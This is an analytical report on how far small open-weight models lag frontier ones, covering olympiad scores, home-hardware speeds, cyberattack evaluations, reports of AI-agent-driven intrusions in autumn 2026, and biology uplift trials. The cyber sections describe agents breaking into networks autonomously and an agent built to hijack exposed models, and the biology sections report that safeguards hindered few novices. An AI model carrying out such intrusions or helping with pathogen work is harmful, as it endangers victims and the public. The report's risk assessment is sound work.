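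Suppose closed models gain *r* points a year, open models gain *q*, and open models are *G* points behind. Closed models had the open models' current score *G*/*r* years ago (the backward lag), and open models will reach the closed models' current score in *G*/*q* years (the forward lag). The forward lag is longer whenever open models improve more slowly than closed ones.

scaling01 calculated both for Kimi K3. The model had a preliminary ECI of 155.5, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, had an estimated 161. Moonshot's models had been gaining 13.8 points a year, so the missing 5.5 points would take almost five months. Another three months had already passed since April, which makes a forward lag of about eight months. scaling01's fitted trend for Moonshot gives 8.6 months. The trend for all leading Chinese models gives 11, with a range of 8.7 to 14.4, or roughly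 twice the backward lag.

Anthropic had published a score for Mythos Preview only on its own version of the ECI, so even the target is an estimate. Developers of closed models also do not release some of their best models, which makes both kinds of lag look shorter than they are.

### The olympiad lag and the Densing Law

Gold-medal scores on the 2025 olympiad problems give a simpler timeline.

| | Mathematics (IMO) | Programming (IOI) |
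|---|---|---|
| First closed system | July 2025 | August 2025 |
| First open-weight model | November 2025 (DeepSeekMath-V2, 671B) | October 2025 (gpt-oss-120b) |
| First 30B-A3B model | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| Lag from closed system to 30B-A3B | 8 months | 7 months |

Both lags are within the 6 to 12 months that Epoch AI found for models that run on a gaming graphics card, so the small models did not reach olympiad level unusually soon after the frontier models.

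They are earlier than the Densing Law predicts. At 3.3 months per halving, the reduction from Speciale's 671 billion parameters to Cascade 2's 30 billion should have taken 15 months, but it took less than four. That means the number of parameters needed for gold halved about every three and a half weeks. If that rate had continued, a model with 1 billion parameters would have won gold by about July 2026, but nobody seems to have reported one.

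One reason the comparison isn't a fair test of the law is that a medal is a threshold, and the first model to pass it need not be the smallest that could have. At the IOI, for example, gpt-oss-120b passed the gold cutoff five months before Cascade 2, with four times as many parameters. The law predicts that a fourfold reduction in size, or two halvings, takes 6.6 months, so the smaller model was only slightly early. Measuring from a 671-billion-parameter model instead makes progress look much faster.

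Cascade 2 learned from Speciale's proofs, so the four months mainly measure how long NVIDIA took to train a student model once a good teacher was available. The law covers only base models, without contest training or a long search.

The contest models' specialisation may not be the whole explanation, however. The general-purpose Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, released less than three months after DeepSeek-V3.2, scores within two points of it on the ECI, well within the margin of error. Density may be growing faster than the law predicts, or the index may not be very sensitive to what large models do better. The second possibility would explain why Alibaba's 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 scores only about one point more than the 35-billion-parameter one, although it solves nearly twice as many medium-difficulty contest problems.

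GPT-5.6 Sol earned full marks in Cline's test on the 2026 IMO, so comparing the best models now takes harder problems. FrontierMath includes some at research level. On that test, according to scaling01, even Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a closed model seven months older. A small model with a gold-medal score has caught up with the July 2025 frontier in olympiad mathematics, but its lag in research mathematics is probably much longer.

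### Qwen4-35B-A3B on home hardware

In early December 2026, Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that anyone may use and modify. It completes 61.8% of the programming tasks in DeepSWE v1.1, according to Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, a guide to running the model at home. Weeks earlier, the best score among open-weight models with fewer than 100 billion parameters was Inkling 2 Mini's 48.2%.

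Qwen4's 35B model is larger than its name suggests. Its Hugging Face page, published by Alibaba's Qwen team, lists 57 billion parameters. Kellogg (2026), in *Qwen4’s 35B is really about 55B*, explains that 20.5 billion of these are in a lookup table outside the main model, and that a separate module of about 2 billion drafts several tokens at a time.

The table stores information about short sequences of tokens. In Kellogg's example, "New York City", the model reaches "City" and looks up the last two tokens and the last three. Eight formulas each convert a sequence into one row number, so the model reads 16 rows for the two sequences. Each row holds 128 numbers learned in training, and the 16 rows together form a list of 2,048 numbers that goes into the attention part of an early layer.

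Because each token needs only 16 rows, the table can stay in the computer's main memory or on its solid-state drive (SSD) instead of in the graphics card's faster, more expensive memory. This could be a cheap way to store facts, which take up parameters but need little computing. Finding out whether the table makes the model more knowledgeable would require testing factual recall with and without it.

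According to Unsloth, the rest of the model needs 17.2 to 19.4 GB of memory at 3 bits per parameter, 20.5 to 24.7 GB at 4 bits, and 40.5 GB at 8 bits, plus some working memory in each case. Versions with about 1 bit per parameter need only 10 GB, but so much rounding is likely to reduce quality a lot. Even rounding to 4 bits loses some quality. Aleinikov (2026) reports in *Qwen 4 (Qwen4-35B-A3B)*, a summary of other people's tests, that one of Unsloth's 4-bit versions keeps 95.2% of the original's accuracy.

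InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here* measured how fast the 4-bit version writes on two older gaming cards, with one answer at a time.

| Card and setup | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| RTX 3090 (24 GB), lookup table in main memory | 126.6 |
| RTX 3090, lookup table on SSD | 123.5 |
| RTX 3090, lookup table and all experts in main memory | 41.6 |
| RTX 3060 (12 GB), some experts in main memory | 33.7 |
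| For comparison: RTX 3090, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 173.2 |

Moving the table to the SSD reduces the speed by only 2%. Moving all the experts off the card makes the model three times slower but reduces the card memory it needs from 22.3 GiB to 3.5 GiB, so even a cheap card can run it. Putting the table on the card makes the model much slower with the software InsiderLLM used. In a test with a 1-bit version, small enough to allow it, the speed fell to 2.25 tokens per second, about sixty times slower than with the table in main memory.

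Long texts need less additional memory than Epoch AI assumed in 2025. It estimated that a 20,000-token answer would need 15 GiB on top of the weights. On the RTX 3090, Qwen4 used 22.3 GiB in a test with 8,000 tokens and 22.5 GiB with room for 32,000.

Other home setups run at similar speeds. RigBase's *2x RTX 3090* (2026) lists 163.8 tokens per second for Qwen4 on two linked cards, and Aleinikov reports 60 to 77 on an Apple computer with an M4 Pro chip.

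### Larger models streamed from disk

A mixture-of-experts model that doesn't fit in memory can still run if the computer reads experts from the SSD when the router selects them. *A 150B MoE on a Developer Laptop* (Stevens, 2026) describes a test of this on a work laptop with 61 GB of main memory and no usable graphics processor. The model was a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash from which another developer had removed about half of the experts, leaving 150 billion parameters that take up 84.7 GB.

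The software keeps in memory the parts that every token needs and the experts that the current text uses most. It reads the other experts from the drive. The laptop generated 1.11 tokens per second. In a run of about three minutes, it spent less than 11 seconds reading from the drive, which Stevens had expected to be the bottleneck. An infinitely fast drive would have raised the speed only to about 1.18 tokens per second. Calculation apparently took most of the time, so a laptop like this would need a faster processor to run the model much faster.

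At that speed, a 100,000-token proof takes 25 hours. The full DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points in Cline's IMO test with single answers, so a laptop could in principle write about one olympiad solution a day at close to gold level if the reduced model is as good as the original. Stevens did not test whether it is, and the one answer he prints contains a factual error about the model's own design.

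### How long an olympiad search takes at home

Cascade 2's IMO search is much larger than a single answer, with 128 proofs and 8,192 checks in the first round. If its drafts and checks are as long as SU-01's were on the 2026 USAMO, one round on one problem takes

128 × 106,000 + 8,192 × 28,700 ≈ 249 million tokens,

and checking accounts for 95% of it. If the five problems that Cascade 2 solved each needed one round and the sixth used all eight, the whole olympiad would take about 3.2 billion tokens.

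Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has about as many active parameters as Cascade 2, so its 173 tokens per second on an RTX 3090 is a reasonable estimate of Cascade 2's speed on that card. At that speed, the card would need seven months if it generated one answer at a time.

A graphics card writes tokens faster when it works on many answers at once, because it usually spends more time fetching parameters from memory than calculating with them, and it can use the fetched parameters for several answers. The gain is smaller for MoE models, because different answers use different experts. In Cascade 2's network, one token uses 3.6 billion parameters, while 64 answers together use nearly all 31.6 billion at every step. The card fetches about nine times as much data but writes 64 times as many tokens, so it is about seven times as fast, at roughly 1,250 tokens per second.

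| Search | Tokens | One answer at a time | 64 answers at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| SU-01, one problem, first draft correct | 330,000 | 32 minutes | – |
| SU-01, one problem, full budget | 30 million | 2 days | – |
| Cascade 2, one problem, one round | 249 million | 17 days | 2.3 days |
| Cascade 2, all six problems | 3.2 billion | 7 months | 1 month |

The last column is an estimate from first principles, not a measurement. The card also needs enough free memory for 64 long texts, which a 24 GB card holding a 4-bit model may not have. The speed at which the RTX 3090 reads a prompt is a generous upper limit on how fast it can generate text, because it processes hundreds of tokens together when reading. InsiderLLM measured this reading speed at 5,891 tokens per second for Qwen3.6. Even at that speed, the full search would take six days.

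The number of tokens is just as uncertain. If Cascade 2's checks averaged 10,000 tokens, the total would fall to 1.2 billion, which would take 11 days when generating 64 answers at once. If all six problems needed eight rounds, the total would rise to almost 12 billion, which would take nearly four months. Newer cards are faster, but one card could not finish the search in the contest's nine hours under any of these assumptions.

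SU-01's loop, which works on one proof at a time, is much better suited to a home computer and takes between half an hour and a couple of days per problem. In programming, NVIDIA's Nano-CC needed at most 6,000 programs for its gold-medal score at the IOI. At 100,000 tokens each, the card would take 40 days to write these one at a time, or about six days writing 64 at once. The search method therefore matters more than the card, and someone with one gaming card can already get olympiad-level proofs from an open model.

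### Renting, buying and the price of memory

Someone who doesn't want to wait can pay a company to run the model. Aleinikov gives a price of about $0.06 per million input tokens for Qwen4. Output tokens usually cost several times as much. If they cost $0.30 to $0.60 per million, SU-01's half-hour problem would cost 10 to 20 cents, and its full budget for one problem would cost $9 to $18. The whole Cascade 2 search would cost roughly $1,000 to $2,000.

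A card costs about as much as that one large search. In August 2025, the RTX 5090 sold for under $2,500, according to Epoch AI. Running a 350-watt card continuously for a month uses about 250 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs far less than 3.2 billion rented tokens. A card therefore soon pays for itself if its owner runs many long searches, but renting is cheaper for occasional use.

The main advantage of renting chips is speed. At the 2026 IMO, NVIDIA's chips generated about 480,000 tokens per GPU-hour with a model that has 55 billion active parameters. If a model with 3 billion active parameters ran proportionally faster, Cascade 2's search would need roughly 400 GPU-hours, and 45 rented chips could finish it within the contest's nine hours. But a company that hosts a model can usually see what customers ask it and close their accounts, and a model on a home card has no such oversight.

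Home hardware has also become more expensive. Demand from AI data centres has made memory chips scarce, and Android Authority reported in December 2026 that the market research firm IDC expects average smartphone prices to rise by about 29% in 2026 and PC shipments to fall by about 14%. Qwen4's design reduces one part of the cost, because its lookup table can stay on an SSD instead of taking up 11.5 GB on the graphics card. The shortage mainly affects people who need to buy a new computer. Anyone who already owns an RTX 3090, a card released in 2020, can run Qwen4 at 127 tokens per second.

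## Small open models in cyberattacks

A model that wins gold in programming contests isn't necessarily useful for attacking computer systems. An attack can involve finding a flaw in software, writing a program that takes advantage of it (an exploit), and moving through the victim's network to reach something valuable. Some of these tasks resemble contest problems more than others.

Of the tasks in a cyberattack, writing an exploit is the most like contest programming, because the answer is a single program and running it shows whether it works. Looking for flaws is similar if someone has already picked out the relevant code, but a model doesn't learn whether a suspected flaw is real until somebody tests it. An intrusion is a long agent task with dozens of steps, and Cascade 2 did much worse on such tasks than a general-purpose model of its size.

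Nobody seems to have published a security test of Cascade 2, Nano-CC or any other small contest model. The available evidence comes from general-purpose open models, most of them large.

### The Condensing Law

*Condensing Law of Security Information* (Tan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) extends the Densing Law's line of research to security and argues, unusually, that models get worse at security tasks beyond a certain size. The paper measures how well a model recognises abnormal inputs, such as a malicious web request among ordinary ones, rather than its skill at carrying out attacks.

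Large models are good at guessing what incomplete or damaged text should have been. According to the paper, this is a disadvantage in security, because a model may silently "repair" an abnormal input and lose the evidence of an attack. The argument uses two quantities. *K* is the information a model holds about normal data. *R* is the share of security information that survives inside the model,

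*R* = *I*(*Z*; *S*) / *I*(*A*; *S*)

where *A* is the input, *S* is the correct label (for instance, "attack" or "normal"), *Z* is the model's internal representation of the input, and *I* measures how many bits one quantity reveals about another. If *R* is 1, the representation keeps everything the input reveals about the label.

Tan and colleagues prove that a model can't restore normal content reliably unless *K* is high, that reliable restoration puts a low ceiling on *R*, and that a low *R* forces a high error rate. They then define usable security information as

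*U* = *K* × *R*

and conjecture that *K* rises with model size while *R* falls, so that *U* peaks at an intermediate size. For example, if *K* went from 1 to 2 to 3 and *R* from 0.9 to 0.6 to 0.3, *U* would go from 0.9 to 1.2 and back to 0.9.

The theorems don't establish that such a peak exists. The paper acknowledges that multiplying the two quantities is an assumption. It also estimates the peak by multiplying a minimum for *K* by a maximum for *R*, which gives neither a minimum nor a maximum for the product. The ceiling on *R* applies only if the later layers receive only the repaired input. In a standard transformer, each layer adds to the numbers it receives instead of replacing them, so traces of the original input can survive.

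The experiments give the idea some support. The team ran 31,067 values from web requests, 11,763 of them attacks, through the Pythia models, which differ in size but were trained on the same text in the same order. In larger models, the average representations of attacks and normal requests were closer together at both layers examined. But two groups with similar averages can still be easy to separate if each is tightly clustered. Layer 12 also comes proportionally earlier in a large model than in a small one, so it may have a different function in each.

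In the second experiment, twelve current models assessed 1,000 sequences of code, network traffic, system logs and agent actions. Mid-sized models scored highest, but the models also differ in their training, so size may not be the cause. If the law holds, a defender might do best to screen traffic with a mid-sized model. The law gives no reason to expect small models to be good at attacking.

### Finding flaws in code

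Researchers at AISLE, which sells AI systems for finding software flaws, made the most direct comparison of model sizes. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tests whether cheaper models can rediscover 95 real flaws that AISLE's systems had found in eight open-source projects, including OpenSSL and curl.

For each flaw, the model received one to seven source files, with a median of 911 lines in total, at least one of which contained the flaw. It first wrote a briefing on what the code does and who can send data to it, then reported up to five suspected flaws. Three reviews and a final decision removed weak reports. This process ran four times. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, compared the remaining reports with the known flaw and gave credit only if the location, cause, conditions for an attack and impact all matched.

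| Model | Total and active parameters | Flaws found in four runs (of 95) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | not public | 65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284B-A13B | 62 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117B-A5.1B | 52 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35B-A3B | 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21B-A3.6B | 40 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119B-A6.5B | 38 |

Size helps, but not consistently. The larger gpt-oss model, gpt-oss-120b, has more than five times as many parameters as the smaller one and found 12 more flaws. Yet Qwen nearly matched gpt-oss-120b with less than a third of its parameters, and Mistral Small 4, the second-largest open model in the test, found the fewest.

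Ficek and colleagues also tested three of these models in their contest study. On the 2025 IOI, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.6 scored almost the same with one answer per problem, and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored about a third more. The flaw counts here follow a similar pattern, with 52 for gpt-oss-120b, 50 for Qwen3.6 and 62 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Three models are far too few to establish that contest scores predict this skill, but the results are compatible with that idea.

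Repeated attempts help here too. On average, one run found 68% of the flaws that the same model found in four runs. Combining models helped more, because they tended to miss different flaws. Twelve runs divided among three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66, while four runs of GPT-5.6 Luna found 65 for $128.

The programming language mattered more than the choice of model. The median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript but only 31% of those in C. Of the 11 flaws that no model found, nine were in C, the language of OpenSSL, curl and much other internet infrastructure. Simecek and colleagues suggest that in C the relevant evidence often lies outside the files the model sees.

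The test is much easier than finding flaws in practice because someone has already chosen the files. A user could run a cheap model on every file in a project, but would get many false alarms. With the briefing, models reported about four suspected flaws for each known one they found, and nobody checked whether the others were real. Every task contained a flaw, so the test doesn't measure how often a model reports flaws in sound code. The known flaws were also public, so they may have been in the training data.

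Simecek and colleagues mention a smaller AISLE test from April 2026 that used flaws found by frontier models. Open models with 3 to 5 billion active parameters reproduced much of the published analysis, again after someone had isolated the relevant code. Small models can therefore analyze many serious flaws when given the relevant code, but there is much less evidence that they can find that code themselves.

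### Writing exploits

Published exploit tests cover much larger models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 by the UK's AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The previous best open-weight model scored 24%, and the best closed models scored well above both.

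GLM-5.3 came much closer to the frontier in a different test. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI research on software vulnerabilities, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Claude Mythos Preview. If both models made about 410 independent attempts, the two-point difference could easily be due to chance. GLM-5.3 came out four months after Anthropic's partners gained access to Mythos Preview, and CAISI also estimated that it was about four months behind the US frontier.

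The survey's own estimates of the delay are longer. On twelve security benchmarks, open-weight models matched closed models' scores about eight months later (range 5.4 to 10 months). For finding and confirming flaws at an expert standard, the delay was about a year. These estimates average over more tests and earlier models, so GLM-5.3's result could mean that the gap has narrowed or only that the model did well on one test.

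GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are far too large for a home computer, so neither result shows what a small model can do. Johnson (2026), in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, reports that researchers are increasingly worried about cheaper, more efficient models, but a cheap model isn't necessarily small enough to run on a gaming card. It would be especially informative to test how well a 30B-A3B model exploits flaws when it gets many attempts at each, because running each attempt gives the model the kind of feedback that let Nano-CC pass the IOI gold cutoff.

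### Long intrusions

The cyber tests AISI used to estimate that open models were 4 to 7 months behind include short tasks and long intrusions. There are 70 short tasks. A person with general technical knowledge could solve the easiest 18, while the hardest eight need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Models had five attempts at each short task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

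AISI tests how well models carry out long intrusions using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks on its own. The range with published results has about 20 computers and 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks: similar closed model | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
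| 32-step range: similar closed model | Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older | below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Estimated cost of a 100-million-token run | $46 | $1.19 |

Both open models were further behind on the cyber range than on the short tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't match a seven-month-old closed model that was not the best of its time, so its lag there was longer than AISI's overall estimate suggests. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

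AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long plan. The second explanation would fit the general agent benchmarks, where small models lag mainly because of their training. If it is right, the limitation would be temporary.

The ranges are easier than well-defended networks, since nobody is watching for intruders and setting off an alarm has no consequences. But AISI did little to optimise the open models' performance, so a determined user could probably get better results from them. *Sovereign by necessity?* concludes that a few closed models are no longer the only ones that can attack a weakly defended company network from start to finish.

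A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability if the best models are improving quickly. AISI also measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a given reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the horizon at 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a closed model can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as an open model that lags it by 4 to 7 months.

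No one appears to have published a cyber range result for a model that fits on a gaming card. On general tests, such models were roughly five months behind the best open ones. If the same lag held on the range, they would be 9 to 12 months behind the best closed models and could complete tasks only about a sixth to a quarter as long as those models can. This is a very rough estimate, and the widening gap on the range suggests that small models may do worse than this.

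Frontier models have also improved since AISI's test. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced on 1 December 2026 that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest range, which had no deliberately planted flaws.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

As of late September, real attacks had not yet kept up with the test results. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

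Two months later, the NCSC described a marked rise since September in its post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model plan and carry out an attack. Security teams developed these frameworks to test their own defences. Attackers combined them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). These resellers sell unauthorised access to hosted models. Some victims suffered outages, and attackers gained control of other victims' systems.

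None of the weaknesses were new. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributes the frameworks' advantage to their speed, thoroughness, low cost and how quickly they learn from failed attempts.

The security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that leave more and more decisions to AI agents. Its analyst Eric Loui told a conference in November that older open models such as DeepSeek's worked well enough for many attackers. He described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker gave the agent only the target and a general goal, and the agent broke in after 90 minutes.

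On 5 December, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation described largely automated campaigns that had targeted government, law enforcement and other critical sectors worldwide since at least October. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which uses the US administration's official term for AI, focuses on ARTEX, an open-source testing framework that the NCSC also considers the most prominent. Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" such attacks on federal, state and local bodies and infrastructure operators.

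It is hard to tell how large the rise is. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Hacker News, the FBI gives no number of incidents and names no victims, and people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. In *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, Kobie (2026) describes a report that some security firms can't keep up with demand, though others disagree. The warnings from the NCSC, the FBI and CISA are good evidence of an increase, but they don't show how many attacks would have succeeded without AI.

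### How much of this needs small models?

Small open models have probably played very little part in cyberattacks so far. The NCSC mentions both open models and resold access but not how often attackers use each, and the FBI notice identifies no models. The only open model family that Loui named was DeepSeek's, whose main models are very large. In *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, Forlini (2026) reports that experts attribute the attacks to powerful new models, which also suggests that small ones play little part.

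Attackers can use a large model without owning the hardware by renting an open one, buying illegally resold access to a closed one, or hijacking one that somebody else is running. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that attackers built to hijack models. Some attackers use a closed model until the developer notices. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) lists operations that Anthropic disrupted, including a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations.

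Price is no reason to choose a small model either. At DeepSeek's advertised prices, AISI's estimate for a long run with V4 Pro was $1.19. Writing 100 million tokens on an RTX 3090 would take about nine days, and the electricity alone would cost more than that. (A real run would be faster, because much of the text is input that the model only has to read.)

A small model's main advantage for an attacker is that no hosting company oversees its use. Someone with a few data-centre chips can already run a large open model privately, but far more people can do the same with a small model on a gaming card. Today's attackers don't seem to need this privacy, but it would matter more if hosting companies and developers became better at stopping misuse.

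ARTEX shows that withdrawing software after its release achieves little, and published model weights would be just as hard to recall. ThreatRoundup reports that attackers were abusing ARTEX within weeks of its release in July, and that it disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. A count of ARTEX control panels visible on the internet up to 24 November found 8,427, and 90% of them first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and legitimate testers.

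### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. By July 2026, AISLE had been credited with finding 287 publicly registered flaws in 78 projects, 134 of them of high or critical severity. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that open models are most useful to defenders as parts of a larger system, for example to filter suspected flaws or draft patches. Open models can also examine private code that a company isn't allowed to send to an outside service.

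Defenders usually know their own systems better than attackers do, and they can fix a flaw permanently. Current attack frameworks generate a lot of suspicious activity, which makes them fairly easy to detect. The NCSC says good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it has seen. Experts interviewed for *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) argue that established controls can contain most of the threat. The FBI recommends exposing fewer systems to the internet, replacing permanent machine passwords with short-lived ones, and isolating compromised systems automatically, because attacks now move faster than people can respond.

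The NCSC's statement is about attacks that exploited familiar weaknesses, so it doesn't show that the same practices would stop a model that can discover new flaws by itself. Attackers who now succeed against poorly defended targets have little reason to try anything harder. The NCSC also warns that future frameworks may be stealthier.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that after a flaw is found, a patch protects people only once someone has validated it, distributed it and persuaded users to install it. Cheap models can make the early stages of this process harder if they flood maintainers with false alarms. *Demystifying the Mythos* notes that a model with lower precision may save money on finding candidate flaws but lose those savings later in the process.

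The Record reported in May that the NCSC was telling organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI exposed flaws that had gone unnoticed for years. Rapid patching has risks too, and Johnson reports that it appears to have contributed to some of the US outages in November. An attacker loses little when an automated attempt fails, but a defender's automated system can shut down a hospital or a bank by mistake. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough.

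Open models lag behind the best closed ones, so a software maker with access to those closed models can look for flaws months before attackers can download a comparable model, and probably longer before a home computer can run one. A few months may be enough for a browser that updates itself within days. The head start is of little help to an organisation with old, unmaintained equipment, because its known flaws will still be there when the small models catch up.

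## Biological misuse and the safeguards of downloaded models

Biology is less self-contained than an olympiad problem and harder to check than a program. Someone who wants to misuse a dangerous microbe needs specialised knowledge, practised laboratory skills, equipment and materials that are hard to get. An experiment may take days to fail, and the failure often doesn't reveal which step went wrong. So a model can't improve a laboratory procedure the way NVIDIA's Nano-CC improved its olympiad programs, by submitting dozens of versions and reading the scores.

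OpenAI reported some sign of this difference in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Taking gpt-oss-120b's most common answer over many attempts at the same biology question did not raise its scores on troubleshooting or on unwritten laboratory knowledge. The searches that won olympiad golds are stronger than this kind of voting, but they need a model that can recognise its own mistakes, which is harder when only an experiment can reveal them.

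Bojie Li's knowledge probes suggest that facts don't compress into small models while reasoning does. If so, small models should lag further behind large ones in biology than in mathematics. Search narrows that gap, but a person with a search engine can find the same pages, so the model only helps by choosing, explaining and combining them. It also can't look up skills that nobody has written down.

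### What open models know about viruses

The non-profit SecureBio writes tests of practical laboratory knowledge. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results on four of them for 13 open-weight models, including the company's own Beam (501B-A23B). In three tests, each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if the model selects all the true ones and no others. A random guess would be right about one time in 15 with four statements and one time in 1,000 with ten. The fourth test, on advanced research problems, requires written answers.

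| Score (%) | Expert reference | Beam (501 billion) | Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33 | 48.5 | 59.3 |
| Advanced research problems | 14 | 37.9 | 47.9 |
| Virology, text questions only | 21.1 | 52.0 | 50.5 |
| Human pathogens | 31 | 61.0 | 60.0 |

Both models score well above the expert reference on every test. Kimi K3 has 5.6 times as many parameters as Beam and leads by 10 to 11 points on the two general tests, close to the 12 points that Bojie Li's trend predicts. Beam is slightly ahead on virology and human pathogens. The two models come from different companies, so the gaps between them may also reflect differences in training, but the other results also suggest that size matters less on the pathogen test. All 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61% on it, including gpt-oss-120b, which has less than a twentieth of Kimi K3's parameters.

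Nobody appears to have published scores on these tests for a 30B-A3B model. If Bojie Li's trend applied, going from 117 billion parameters to 30 billion would lower the score by about 9 points. A small model would still score at least 39% on human pathogens, above the expert reference of 31%. This is a rough extrapolation from a different kind of test, but it gives little reason to assume that small models know too little virology to matter.

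The tests measure answers to questions, not the ability to plan or carry out an experiment. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues found that models fell far short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Models do better on computer-based biology tasks that can be checked automatically. In one, a model designs DNA fragments that a laboratory could later join together, and a program checks the design. In Reflection AI's comparison, 11 of the 13 models solved each of ten sequences at least once in three attempts. Small models may lag less on tasks like this, which resemble programming, than on factual questions.

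### Trials with novices

Uplift is how much more capable a model makes a person, as distinct from what the model knows. Researchers measure it by comparing people who have a model with people who have only other tools. Two trials published in February 2026 gave AI to novices and had very different results.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based problems. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically did one coding task each, either with AI or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

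Novices using the models also outscored experts on three of the four tests with expert results, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. The models named in the study, such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, are all closed. Their safeguards did little to hinder participants, 89.6% of whom reported little difficulty obtaining information with possible harmful uses.

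Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a larger trial in a real, fully equipped laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience used a harmless virus to attempt five tasks that model how researchers produce a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions, and their only instruction was safety training and a short course on using AI. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with safety classifiers switched off.

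Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though this difference could be due to chance (P = 0.059). The AI group also reached 21 of the 22 tracked intermediate steps at a higher rate. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

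These results make a very large effect unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The two trials conflict less than they seem to. In the laboratory trial, models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often suggested wrong sequences and reagents, which novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. AI seems to help a great deal with questions that have a written answer and much less with work that depends on practice. The laboratory trial also supplied the equipment and materials, which a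 real attacker would have to obtain.

Both trials used models from mid-2025, so they are out of date as tests of frontier models. They are more informative about the models people can download today, because on Epoch AI's general index the open Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scores only slightly below o3, which was available in both trials. But models with similar general ability may differ in biological knowledge, and nobody seems to have repeated either trial with a model that fits on a gaming graphics card.

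The only trial of open models that appears to be public is much smaller. Reflection AI recruited 20 people without a science education and gave them five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. Ten used an early version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3. An expert gave zero points to nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users. The average was 0.4 points for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi, but one Kimi user scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi average would have been about 1.1.

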